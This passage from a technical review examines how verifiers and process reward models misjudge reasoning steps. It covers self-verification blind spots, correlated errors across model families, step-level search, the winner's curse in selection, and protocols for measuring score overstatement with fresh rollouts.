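To separate the effect of how closely a verifier is related to the generator from the effect of model strength, every verifier has to judge the same wrong answers from several generators. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with six models that answer questions about medical images. Across five datasets, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. The team then gave each model wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without naming the source. Their statistical analysis accounts for differences in how lenient the verifiers are and in how hard each generator's errors are to spot.

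All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At these ratios, a verifier that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own. This is the clearest evidence of a shared blind spot among the studies here, because neither general leniency nor a generator's overall strength can explain it. However, the result is for medical images, and the team found that models accept far more wrong answers about these than about general images.

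Jin and colleagues tested whether the proposed answer influences the verifier by asking the model to solve the problem again without seeing that answer. In 79.0% of cases, it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. Hiding the proposed answer doesn't remove the blind spot in these cases, because the model makes the mistake again independently.

Repeated feedback from such a verifier also rarely led to a correction. In a five-round loop, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong when the verifier accepted them, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

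Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, examined a different effect, whether a model treats the same error differently depending on who appears to have written it. Tsui inserted identical errors either into the model's own unfinished answer or into the user's message and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot is

1 − (success rate with the error in its own answer) / (success rate with the error in the user's message).

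If a model succeeds 60% of the time when an error is in the user's message but 21% of the time when the same error is in its own answer, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in success. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained for long reasoning.

This average doesn't measure how often a verifier misses its generator's errors, because the errors were inserted and a separate verifier reads each step as text from outside, a condition in which the models did better. In a smaller, more relevant test in the same paper, Tsui showed models their own errors but presented them as someone else's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest or failed to use it.

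### Can repeated checks remove a blind spot?

If a verifier's judgment varies between runs, a system could run it several times on an answer and accept the answer only if every run accepts it. Han (2026) shows in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* why this helps less than one might expect.

In Han's model, each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check. A mistake that the verifier easily recognizes has a low α, and one in its blind spot has an α near 1. Given α, the checks are independent, so the wrong answer passes k of them with probability αᵏ. If correct answers always pass and a share p of all answers are correct, the share of correct answers among those that pass all k checks is

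p / (p + (1 − p) · E[αᵏ]),

where E[αᵏ] is the average of αᵏ over the generator's wrong answers.

Suppose a quarter of the wrong answers have a probability α = 0.9 of passing each check, and the rest have α = 0.1. The average is 0.30, so the first check removes 70% of the errors. Three quarters of the remaining errors have α = 0.9, so the second check removes only 30% of what is left. Each further check removes a smaller share, because the errors that survive are mostly ones the verifier tends to accept.

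Han gives figures for a case in which half the answers are correct, a check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3:

| Number of checks | Share correct if the checks were independent | Share correct in Han's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.999994 | 0.982 |

After five checks, the real failure rate is 20 times what it would be if the checks were independent, and after ten it is about 3,000 times. It would take about 37 of these checks to be as reliable as five independent ones.

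In this case, α can come very close to 1 but never reaches it, so reliability keeps rising slowly towards 1. If the verifier always accepts some errors, reliability levels off below 1. For example, if half of all answers are correct and a tenth of the wrong ones pass every check, the share of accepted answers that are correct cannot exceed 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, however many checks are run.

More checks can even lower the share of correct answers among those that pass when the verifier also rejects some correct answers. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty. By then the verifier has rejected nearly all correct answers at least once, while a few errors in its blind spot keep passing.

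Han tests the method only on simulated verdicts. These tests show that it can recover the correlation from data that fit the model, but not that real verifiers behave this way. Han partly motivates the model with Tsui's 64.5% figure, but misdescribes it as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking. The basic argument doesn't depend on that figure, because it requires only that some errors be harder for the verifier to catch than others.

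The same reasoning applies when the selector rescores a step it selected. The repeated call is a second verifier, with ρ equal to the share of the error variance that stays the same between calls. The part of the error that varies averages out over many calls, but the stable part remains in every score.

### When does self-checking help?

A shared blind spot makes self-checking less useful, but not necessarily useless. Lu and colleagues found that models from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families could improve somewhat by checking their own solutions. They gained more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while recognizing a wrong fact usually takes the same knowledge as answering the question.

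*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) separates a model's ability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones from its general tendency to accept answers. The model had a sensitivity of 1.78 (0 means guessing) and a strong bias towards acceptance of −1.14 (0 is neutral). Under the standard normal model, it would accept about 98% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. This check is lenient but still informative, because if half the answers were correct, about 62% of the accepted ones would be.

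Checking a fact may even be easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models from four families on invented facts and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it, and when training moved on to other material, they retained the ability to recognize it better than the ability to produce it. But the researchers supplied the wrong answers in these tests, and a model may find it harder to reject its own mistakes.

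When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted both it and the new one as correct. The updated model, as a verifier, has a blind spot for an error it rarely makes as a generator, so the blind spot does little harm when the model checks itself. It would do more harm if the same model checked a generator that had not learned the update.

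The method of checking matters too. Jin and colleagues had the same model solve the question again, turn any disagreement with the proposed answer into one specific question about the image, answer that question without seeing either solution, and base its verdict on what it observed. On average, the model accepted 40% of wrong answers this way, compared with 73% when simply asked for a judgment. The average rates also imply that it accepted fewer correct answers, 62% instead of 84%. If half the answers were correct, the ceiling (the share of accepted answers that are correct) would rise from 54% to 61% at these rates. Self-checking therefore improved, but by much less than the drop in false positives suggests.

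### Does another model family make different mistakes?

Using a verifier from another family should reduce the overlap in errors, but errors are far from independent across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared over 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

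On the first leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers depended more on the models' accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than two otherwise similar models from different companies. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted agreement rose by 13.5 points. Some of this may come from faulty answer keys, since two good models can agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. But if the pattern is real, replacing a strong verifier with an equally strong one from another company removes only part of the correlation between the verifier's errors and the generator's.

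Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. The overestimate was often larger for models from the grader's own company, so using a grader from a different company helped, but graders overestimated weaker models from other companies too.

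*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors among automated judges, both across vendors and between language models and another type of judge. The correlation persisted with each vendor's more capable models. The results don't show whether the cause is similar training, a shared reluctance to give top marks, or disagreement among the human raters. Han cites a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine judges from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

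A model from a different family can also be a worse verifier, and in the formula for two verifiers, its extra noise offsets its lower correlation with the selector. A related model that is as noisy as the selector and has ρ = 0.6 leaves 60% of the selection bias in its estimate. An unrelated model with ρ = 0.3 leaves 30% if it is equally noisy, but 60% if its noise is twice as large. The studies of model families don't report ρ and noise for the candidates from a single prefix, so we can't tell from them which model would give the better estimate for a reasoning step.

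## What happens when selection is repeated at every step of a solution?

A solution with 20 steps gives the verifier 20 chances to pick badly, and the generator uses each chosen step as context when it writes the next candidates. The effect depends on whether an error persists after the step where it arose and on how the system combines the steps' scores.

### How one choice affects the next

A step's true quality is the chance that the generator reaches a correct answer from it, which equals the average true quality of the candidates that follow. In the running example, the best of 16 candidates has an average true quality of 0.625, compared with 0.50 for its own pool, so the next pool averages 0.625. Repeating selection therefore accumulates its gains as well as its mistakes.

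The average winner scores 0.75, which is 0.125 too high. If this error is fresh, meaning that the verifier's errors on the next steps are independent of it, the next candidates average 0.625 and the overstatement disappears until the next selection. If the error is persistent, meaning that the verifier overrates every continuation by the same amount, the next candidates average 0.75.

A PRM normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its error changes only when the text changes. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) splits the error into independent noise and a systematic part that is similar for similar texts. Two continuations of one prefix share most of their text, so the systematic part tends to persist.

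With a single path, a persistent verifier error affects all the new candidates equally, so it does not change which one is chosen. But it keeps the scores high, so a system that backtracks when scores drop will not detect the mistake. With several paths, the error also affects the ranking. Suppose a beam search holds path A, with a true quality of 0.50, and path B, with 0.60, and the verifier has overrated A by 0.20. The generator writes four continuations of each path, with a quality spread and verifier noise of 0.10 each, and the search keeps the two with the highest scores. It ends up with only continuations of A, and so loses the better path, in about 6% of cases if the overrating does not carry over to the continuations and about 50% if it does.

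To test the effect of fresh noise, Joo and Klabjan added independent random errors to a PRM's scores during a beam search on 100 problems. Errors with a standard deviation of 1.0 reduced accuracy by 12.7% of its original value, and those with a standard deviation of 3.0 reduced it by 16.9%. The larger errors would hide most differences between scores on a scale from 0 to 1, yet most of the accuracy remained. This fits the earlier result that independent noise can at worst make selection random.

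### Scoring a whole path

A search can rank paths by the score of the last step, or by the minimum, average, product, sum or maximum of all step scores. When the search keeps only one path, the last step, average, product and sum all choose the same winner, because the candidates share every earlier score. The minimum and maximum can produce ties, because an earlier step may have a more extreme score than any of the new ones. The choice of rule matters more when the search compares paths with different earlier steps.

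Suppose two ten-step paths are equally good and deserve a score of 0.80 at every step. The verifier scores one of them correctly and overrates the other by 0.15, either at step 4 only or from step 4 to the end. The table shows the undeserved advantage of the overrated path:

| Path score | Only step 4 overrated | Steps 4 to 10 overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | none | +0.15 |
| Minimum | none | none |
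| Average | +0.015 | +0.105 |
| Product | 1.19 times as high | 3.33 times as high |
| Sum | +0.15 | +1.05 |
| Maximum | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Persistent errors accumulate when step scores are added or multiplied. If only the last step's score is used, an error specific to an earlier step has no effect, but a persistent error still does. Overrating changes the minimum score only if it affects the weakest step, while underrating any step can lower it. If 20 steps are equally good and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10, the lowest score is 0.19 too low on average, so using the minimum penalizes long solutions. Multiplying the scores also penalizes them, but adding rewards them.

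*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared all six rules in whole-solution best-of-8 on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The last step's score gave an average accuracy of 72.7%, and the minimum, average and product came within a percentage point of that. The maximum reached 68.8% and the sum 67.6%, both significantly worse. In beam search, ranking by the latest score and ranking by the cumulative score gave almost the same accuracy (71.8% and 71.9%).

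The verifier that Gan and colleagues trained combines scores in a way that lets old errors fade. If α is its estimated chance that a step breaks the argument, β the chance that the step repairs it, and p the chance that the argument was valid before, the new estimate is

p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β.

An overestimate in p therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − α − β at each step. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.15, an overestimate of 0.20 falls to 0.07 after five steps. Without repair (β = 0), the estimate is a product over the steps, and the overestimate falls only to 0.15. When the team removed repair from the model, beam search accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.9%. But the overestimate fades only if the later estimates of α and β are accurate. If the verifier keeps mistaking broken arguments for repaired ones, the error persists.

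### How long does a valid path survive?

Suppose a search starts with a valid path and has a 0.95 probability of keeping at least one valid path through each selection. The probability that it still has one after 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. To raise that to 0.90, the probability at each step would have to be about 0.995.

Joo and Klabjan prove a general version of this for step-level best-of-n, in which the chance of losing the path can vary with the step and the search history. They call a prefix viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. A search can lose its last viable path because the verifier picks a wrong candidate or because the generator produces no viable one. If half of the generator's next steps are viable, none of four candidates is viable in 6% of rounds, which is more than the 5% loss in the example. A beam search that keeps w paths is safer, because the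 verifier discards every viable candidate only if at least w wrong ones outscore them all.

The figure of 0.36 depends on two simplifications. The first is that every problem has the same survival rate, although real problems differ in difficulty. If the rate per step is 1.00 on half of the problems and 0.90 on the rest, the average at the first step is still 0.95, but 56% of the paths survive all 20 steps. The second is that a lost path stays lost. This is true by definition for a prefix that no continuation can save, but a generator that can notice and correct its mistakes rarely reaches such a prefix. If each step breaks a valid argument with probability 0.05 and repairs a broken one with probability 0.10, the argument is valid after 20 steps with probability 0.68.

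### How much selection pressure builds up?

We used the Kullback–Leibler divergence earlier to measure selection strength. To calculate it, we divide each selected output's probability under selection by its probability under the generator alone, take the logarithm, and average these logarithms over the selected outputs. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats.

For one round of best-of-n, let u again be a candidate's rank among all possible steps. Without selection, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is

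∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For best-of-4, the divergence at each step is ln 4 − 3/4, or 0.636 nats. These divergences add up, so 20 steps move the distribution by up to 12.7 nats. Whole-solution best-of-n reaches the same value when n is about 900,000. The step-level search generates 80 steps, compared with 18 million for 900,000 solutions of 20 steps each.

This is an upper bound because the formula assumes that no two candidates tie. Generators often write the same step several times, and choosing between identical steps changes nothing. Suppose each point has two possible next steps, and the generator already writes the verifier's preferred step 90% of the time. Best-of-4 then adds 0.105 nats per step. Over 20 steps this comes to 2.1 nats, about as much as best-of-21 applied to whole solutions.

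Two searches with the same divergence can also carry different risks. Suppose one step in 10,000 contains an error that the verifier scores above everything else. A step-level search that sees 80 candidates has less than a 1% chance of encountering such an error, while the 18 million steps in best-of-900,000 would contain about 1,800 of them. Step-level search makes many mild choices instead of one extreme choice, so matching the divergence isn't enough to apply results on overoptimization for whole answers to it.

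### Guided search against repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) ran the most detailed test of how repeated selection behaves as search grows. They used two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. They fine-tuned each generator on the training problems and built two verifiers from it: a value model that estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from a partial solution, and a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. Each verifier started as a copy of its generator, so it may well share that generator's blind spots.

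Yu and colleagues compared beam search, using eight candidates per path, with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes independent solutions without guidance. Both methods produced between 1 and 32 complete solutions. The researchers measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of these solutions is correct.

With one solution per problem, guiding the search with the PRM raised coverage on GSM8K by more than 20 percentage points for both generators. But coverage rose faster with repeated sampling, which was ahead of PRM-guided search at 16 solutions per problem and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling caught up with the value model at four solutions. At 32, it was about 20 points ahead of the value model and nearly 30 ahead of the PRM. Guided search had lower coverage at 32 solutions even though it generated about eight times as many steps for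 the same number of complete solutions.

The next table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points of coverage, with DeepSeekMath as the generator. For the two "unfamiliar" rows, the training data did not include the level being tested.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
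| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Unfamiliar level 4 | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Unfamiliar level 5 | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The losses at 32 solutions are much larger on hard problems than on easy ones, though for the PRM they peak at level 4. Leaving a level out of training adds 6.5 to 8.9 points to the value model's loss but only 1.3 to 2.3 points to the PRM's.

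To find out why searches guided by the value model failed, Yu and colleagues sampled rollouts from the candidates and counted a candidate as valid if any rollout ended correctly. They attributed a failure to generation if the generator produced no valid candidate at some step, and to selection if there were valid candidates but the verifier dropped them all. Selection accounted for 77.1% to 88.6% of failures. They also looked at the first selection alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the verifiers' success at keeping one barely improved and sometimes fell.

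This test is lenient, like the hard labels used to train some PRMs. With the 16 rollouts per candidate used on MATH, a step with a 5% chance of success counts as valid 56% of the time. Some of the selection failures may therefore be cases where the verifier rejected a step that was unlikely to succeed.

### Coverage and lost variety

Coverage measures whether at least one solution is correct, so it equals the accuracy of a single chosen answer only when there is just one solution. In that case the search is step-level best-of-8, and it was ahead in every row of the table, although it was compared with a single unguided solution that took far less computation. The reversal appears when a system produces many solutions and only one of them needs to be correct.

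Part of the reversal may come from lost variety. If 32 solutions all share the same first step, and that step is right for 80% of problems, coverage can't exceed 80%. An unguided generator that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at each problem reaches about 97% coverage after 32 independent attempts. The guided solutions may still be far better individually, and someone who needs one answer from the unguided set still has to identify a correct one.

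Selection can remove variety even if the scores are exactly right on average. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* for a simplified model of reasoning in which some correct paths are common and others rare. A step's score is its exact chance of success, averaged over all problems of one type. Common paths solve more of these problems, so their steps score higher, and with enough candidates, selection almost always picks them over rare ones. Step-level best-of-n and beam search then fail on problems that only a rare path can solve.

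In a simulation by Bu and colleagues, the unguided model took a common valid path 21.7% of the time, a rare valid path 8.1% of the time and an invalid path otherwise. Step-level best-of-15 eliminated the invalid paths, but 99.1% of the paths it selected were common and only 0.9% were rare. The simulation is deliberately simple, whereas a real PRM takes the problem as input and could in principle detect when the usual method won't work.

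### Do stronger verifiers keep the advantage?

More recent experiments mostly measure the accuracy of one final answer, and often compare step-level search with whole-solution selection by the same verifier. Cinquin and colleagues used a stronger pair of models than Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Whole-solution best-of-8 reached 72.7%, step-level best-of-6 reached 71.6% and step-level best-of-20 reached 71.2%. These differences are small, and with p-values of about 0.04 they would not be significant after correcting for the number of methods compared. Beam search was not significantly worse than whole-solution best-of-8. But the tree searches generated considerably more text without improving accuracy, even though there was room to improve, since at least one of eight unguided solutions was right for 79.8% of problems.

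Cinquin and colleagues attribute the result to unreliable scores early in a solution. The correlation between a PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even exact success probabilities would correlate less with correctness at earlier steps, because the outcome is still open, so this decline doesn't prove that the PRM scores early steps less accurately.

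Joo and Klabjan compared PRM-guided beam search with whole-solution best-of-n for two small generators on four benchmarks. With a budget of 16 parallel paths, beam search was more accurate in one of the eight comparisons and less accurate in six. With 64 paths, it was more accurate in four and less accurate in three. Beam search thus improved relative to best-of-n with the larger budget, the opposite of the trend in coverage. Several of these comparisons use AIME sets of only 30 problems.

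The experiments by Gan and colleagues show how much the outcome depends on the verifier. The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH500 with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, which solves 65.8% of the problems without guidance. The figures for whole-solution selection are averages over five values of n from 8 to 128. The beam search kept four paths and tried 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each.

| Verifier | Whole-solution best-of-n | Beam search, 4 continuations | 8 continuations | 12 continuations |
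|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on human step labels | 76.0 | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| Value model trained on final answers | 77.9 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 79.9 | 74.8 | 74.0 | 75.8 |
| PRM with break and repair | 78.3 | 76.0 | 78.6 | 79.8 |

The PRM trained only on human labels improves the generator by about ten points when it selects whole solutions, but makes it worse when it guides each step. A PRM that does well at whole-solution selection may therefore still do badly at step-level search. Of the four PRMs, only the one with break and repair improves both times the number of continuations is increased, and with 12 continuations it does slightly better than whole-solution selection. The two methods' budgets aren't matched, so small differences between their results mean little.

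Guided search can also go wrong when the verifier is used outside its field. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that beam search with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a mathematics verifier, scored 33.6%, 30.9% and then 32.4% on data-analysis tasks as the search budget grew. A much smaller PRM trained for such tasks did better at every budget. The paper suggests that the search exploited the verifier's errors, but the score partly recovered at the largest budget, so the results are weak evidence of a steady decline.

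## How can the overstatement be measured?

Measuring the overstatement requires comparing the verifier's score for the step it chose with an independent estimate of that step's true quality. The usual tests of a verifier don't provide that estimate. They measure accuracy, calibration or ranking over all steps, so a verifier can do well on them and still overrate the steps it chooses.

Bastani and colleagues found this mistake in research on data-driven decisions. They surveyed papers that estimate a policy's benefits with a fitted model, and 25 of them (47%) defended the estimate by citing the model's predictive accuracy. Bastani and colleagues show that neither accuracy nor calibration rules out the winner's curse, even with data from a randomized trial.

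A high overall AUROC isn't enough either, as the discussion of calibration showed. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) proves that the choice within each problem can be no better than random even when the AUROC is arbitrarily close to 1. Its experiments use language models that fill in a text gradually instead of writing from left to right. On 88% of problems with both correct and wrong candidates, its PRM gave the correct ones a higher average score. Yet picking the top-scoring of eight candidates gave 66.3% accuracy, compared with 75.1% for a verifier of finished answers.

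### A protocol with fresh rollouts

The direct method is to run rollouts from the chosen step after the verifier has chosen it:

1. Collect prefixes from the system's own runs, at most one per problem.
2. Sample n candidate steps from each prefix and record the verifier's score for every one.
3. Note the highest-scoring candidate, and draw a second candidate at random from all n.
4. Run fresh rollouts from both steps with the same generator, and count how many end in a correct answer.
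5. Subtract each step's success rate from its score, and average the differences over all prefixes.

The average difference for the random candidate is the baseline bias, and the average difference for the chosen step is the overstatement. The selection bias is the overstatement minus the baseline bias. If the verifier makes the same error on every candidate from a prefix, the subtraction removes that error, because both steps continue the same prefix.

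The random draw has to be made from all the candidates, including the winner. If the winner were excluded, the comparison group would consist only of losers, whose scores tend to be too low. With two candidates and scores that are unbiased before selection, this would double the measured selection bias.

The measured baseline bias also depends on where the prefixes come from. In a search, earlier selections may already have favored prefixes that the verifier overrates, and measuring on prefixes from unguided solutions would miss that part of the bias.

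A researcher can measure how the bias grows with n by sampling 16 candidates once and finding the winner among the first 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each doubling changes the winner only half the time, so the researcher needs to run rollouts from an average of 2.5 different winners per prefix.

Researchers also use "winner's curse" for other quantities. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, distinguishes the selected option's estimate minus its own true value from the same estimate minus the value of the truly best option. In the running example with 16 candidates, the winner scores 0.750, its true quality is 0.625 and the best candidate's is 0.677. The first definition gives 0.125, which is the overstatement as defined here, and the second gives 0.073. The 0.052 difference between them is the regret, the quality lost by not choosing the best candidate.

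The selection bias can be negative. In the earlier example with 2% deceptive errors, a random candidate's score is 0.17 too high on average. With six candidates, the winner is usually a correct step, which scores only 0.80 although it always succeeds. The winner's score is therefore 0.05 too low on average, and subtracting the random candidate's error from the winner's gives a selection bias of −0.22. A PRM that overrates mainly wrong steps may show the same pattern. The winner's success rate should appear next to the bias for every n, because only a fall in that rate shows that more candidates make the choice worse.

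### How many rollouts and prefixes?

Each rollout either succeeds or fails. With a success probability of 0.6, the average of 64 rollouts has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 64) ≈ 0.06.

The estimate for one prefix has an error of about 0.06, which is large when the overstatement itself may be only about 0.1. Averaging over 400 prefixes divides the error by 20, to 0.003.

That figure covers only the randomness of the rollouts. The verifier's error on the winner also varies between prefixes, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 in the running example. Over 400 prefixes, this variation contributes a standard error of 0.004, which brings the total standard error of the overstatement to 0.005. More rollouts per step reduce only the rollout noise, while more prefixes reduce both sources of error. Spreading the same 25,600 rollouts over 3,200 prefixes, with eight per winner, would lower the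 total to about 0.003 but would require generating and scoring eight times as many candidates.

The selection bias is a difference between two averages, so its error is larger, about 0.008 with 400 prefixes and 64 rollouts each from the selected step and one random candidate. Giving four rollouts to each of the 16 candidates, instead of 64 to one random candidate, reduces the error to 0.006. Either error is small enough to measure a bias of 0.125.

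### Separating real differences from rollout noise

Rollouts from every candidate also reveal the quality spread τ, but the success rates vary more than the true qualities do. With m rollouts per candidate, the variance of the observed rates within a prefix is on average

τ² + average of p(1 − p)/m,

where p is a candidate's true success probability. In the running example with eight rollouts, this is 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. The observed rates have a standard deviation of 0.20, twice the true spread.

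Repeated rollouts from the same step show how large the noise is. If a share p̂ of a step's m rollouts succeed, p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1) is an unbiased estimate of that step's noise variance. Subtracting the average of these estimates from the observed variance gives an estimate of τ². A single prefix with 16 candidates is too little data, because the estimate would be negative about a quarter of the time. Averaging over 400 prefixes gives a standard error below 0.001.

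The researcher can estimate the verifier noise σ in the same way. Within a prefix, the variance of the difference between the verifier's score and the observed success rate is σ² plus the same rollout noise, which the researcher again subtracts to get σ².

The reliability r needs no such correction. It is the slope of a regression of success rates on scores among candidates from the same prefix, provided the verifier's errors are independent of quality. Random noise in the success rates makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it, so one rollout per candidate is enough if there are many prefixes. The predicted selection bias is the winner's lead over the average score, multiplied by 1 − r. If the bias measured with fresh rollouts is much larger than predicted, the verifier is probably less reliable among its highest scores than elsewhere.

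The verifier itself can use a related model. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a PRM on rollout counts with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the success probability behind a count vary. The PRM outputs an expected success rate and a measure of its certainty.

### Rollouts that chose a step cannot value it

Suppose 16 steps each have a true success probability of 0.5, and a researcher estimates each step's success rate from eight rollouts. The highest observed rate is at most j/8 only if every step has at most j successes. Using the binomial distribution to calculate the probability of this for each j gives an average highest rate of 0.80. Eight new rollouts from the step with the highest rate would still succeed only half the time on average.

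More rollouts shrink this error but don't eliminate it. With 64 per step, the best rate still averages about 0.61. Fresh rollouts remove the bias, however few there are, because luck in the first set doesn't affect the second.

As in the normal model, the selection bias is largest when the steps are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves, for models compared on accumulating scores, that real differences between them can only reduce the bias. If the quality of the 16 steps follows a beta distribution around 0.5 with a spread of 0.10, the best observed rate averages 0.840 and the true quality of that step averages 0.585. The bias is therefore 0.255, compared with 0.30 for equally good steps.

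The same mistake can exaggerate a verifier's regret. Treating the best observed rate, 0.84, as the quality of the best available step makes the verifier appear to lose 0.21 by choosing a step worth 0.625, but the true loss is 0.05. In this example the verifier is more accurate than the eight rollouts, since its noise of 0.10 equals that of about 24 rollouts per step.

### What happened with prompts

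The most thorough measurements of this kind concern prompts, not reasoning steps. Hu and Tang chose instructions using one set of questions and evaluated them on another. Their model predicted what share of the winner's lead was real, with a mean error of 0.034.

The test relied on held-out results that a working system wouldn't have, so a second estimate of the reliability used only the selection scores, subtracting the noise variance from the spread of scores within each round. This raised the mean error to 0.10. With 16 questions, the winners' average lead was 5.0 points too high before correction and within 0.6 points of the held-out value afterwards.

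They also ran a larger study, with its design and hypotheses fixed in advance. Small Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions in the same way for up to 20 rounds. The tasks were classifying questions, sorting messages from bank customers and solving grade-school math problems. Each run used the same 16, 64 or 256 questions for every selection, and another 600 questions only to measure held-out accuracy. Each of the four combinations of model and task had eight runs.

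With 16 selection questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its held-out accuracy. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the banking task with 16 questions, the score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

Hu and Tang also compared the model's predictions with 72 rewrites that the systems accepted in the first round, before any earlier choice had used the same questions. The figures are the average overstatement of the gain, in percentage points:

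| Selection questions | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The close match at 16 questions is partly luck. For one model, the measured value was 1.9 and the predicted value 5.9 on question classification, and the measured value was 12.9 and the predicted value 7.0 on the banking task. Each figure is based on only four to six accepted rewrites.

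Gains were less inflated when measured against an instruction that had itself won an earlier round. With 16 questions, the inflation was 5.2 points, compared with the model's prediction of 9.7. One likely reason is that the current instruction's score on the reused questions is already too high, so a new rewrite needs a higher score to beat it. A step-level search with a threshold based on earlier scores could behave similarly.

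Newer systems showed the same problem. GEPA, a published tool that improves instructions by analyzing failures, was used with the more recent Qwen3.5-4B on question classification. With 16 validation questions, the improvement was 38.8 points by GEPA's own scores but 19.2 points on held-out data.

Testing the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias in the reported gain and lowered its typical (root-mean-square) error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The corrected estimate is still too imprecise to show whether a single run gained a few points.

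In all these tests, the error comes from using a small random sample of questions. The closest parallel for reasoning steps is choosing a step by its rollouts. A learned verifier can also favor particular kinds of wrong step, and the results for prompts don't measure how much that adds to the error.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports similar measurements for prompts on three classification tasks. The bias grows with the number of prompts and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of test questions. It reaches 8.8 points when 100 questions are used to pick the best of 100 prompts.

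The preprint's explanation, that similarity between prompts inflates the bias, is less convincing. The preprint estimates that a pool of more than 100 prompts behaves like 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws, but fewer independent draws should mean a smaller bias. An accuracy measured on 100 questions has a standard error of at most 5 points, so the best of 3.5 equally good, independent prompts would be overrated by about 5 points at most, not 8.8. Either the "effective" count measures something other than independent errors, or one of the figures is wrong.

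### What rollouts miss

Rollouts measure success probability, so a wrong step counts as good if the generator still reaches the right answer. To measure validity instead, people can give each chosen or random step a single yes-or-no label, with the rest of the protocol unchanged. If about 60% of steps are valid, 400 labels give a standard error of 0.024. Using a model as the judge is cheaper, but it underestimates the bias if the judge and the verifier overrate the same steps.

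Success rates also depend on how the solution continues. The rollouts should use the same generator and sampling settings as the real system, but even then they leave out the benefit of later selections. Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.6% of MATH500 problems in single unguided attempts, but 53.6% with the beam search that Park and colleagues ran. An average score of 0.50 on these problems would overestimate unguided success by 0.27 and underestimate success with the search by 0.04. Measuring success with the search requires running the complete search from each step, which takes far more compute.

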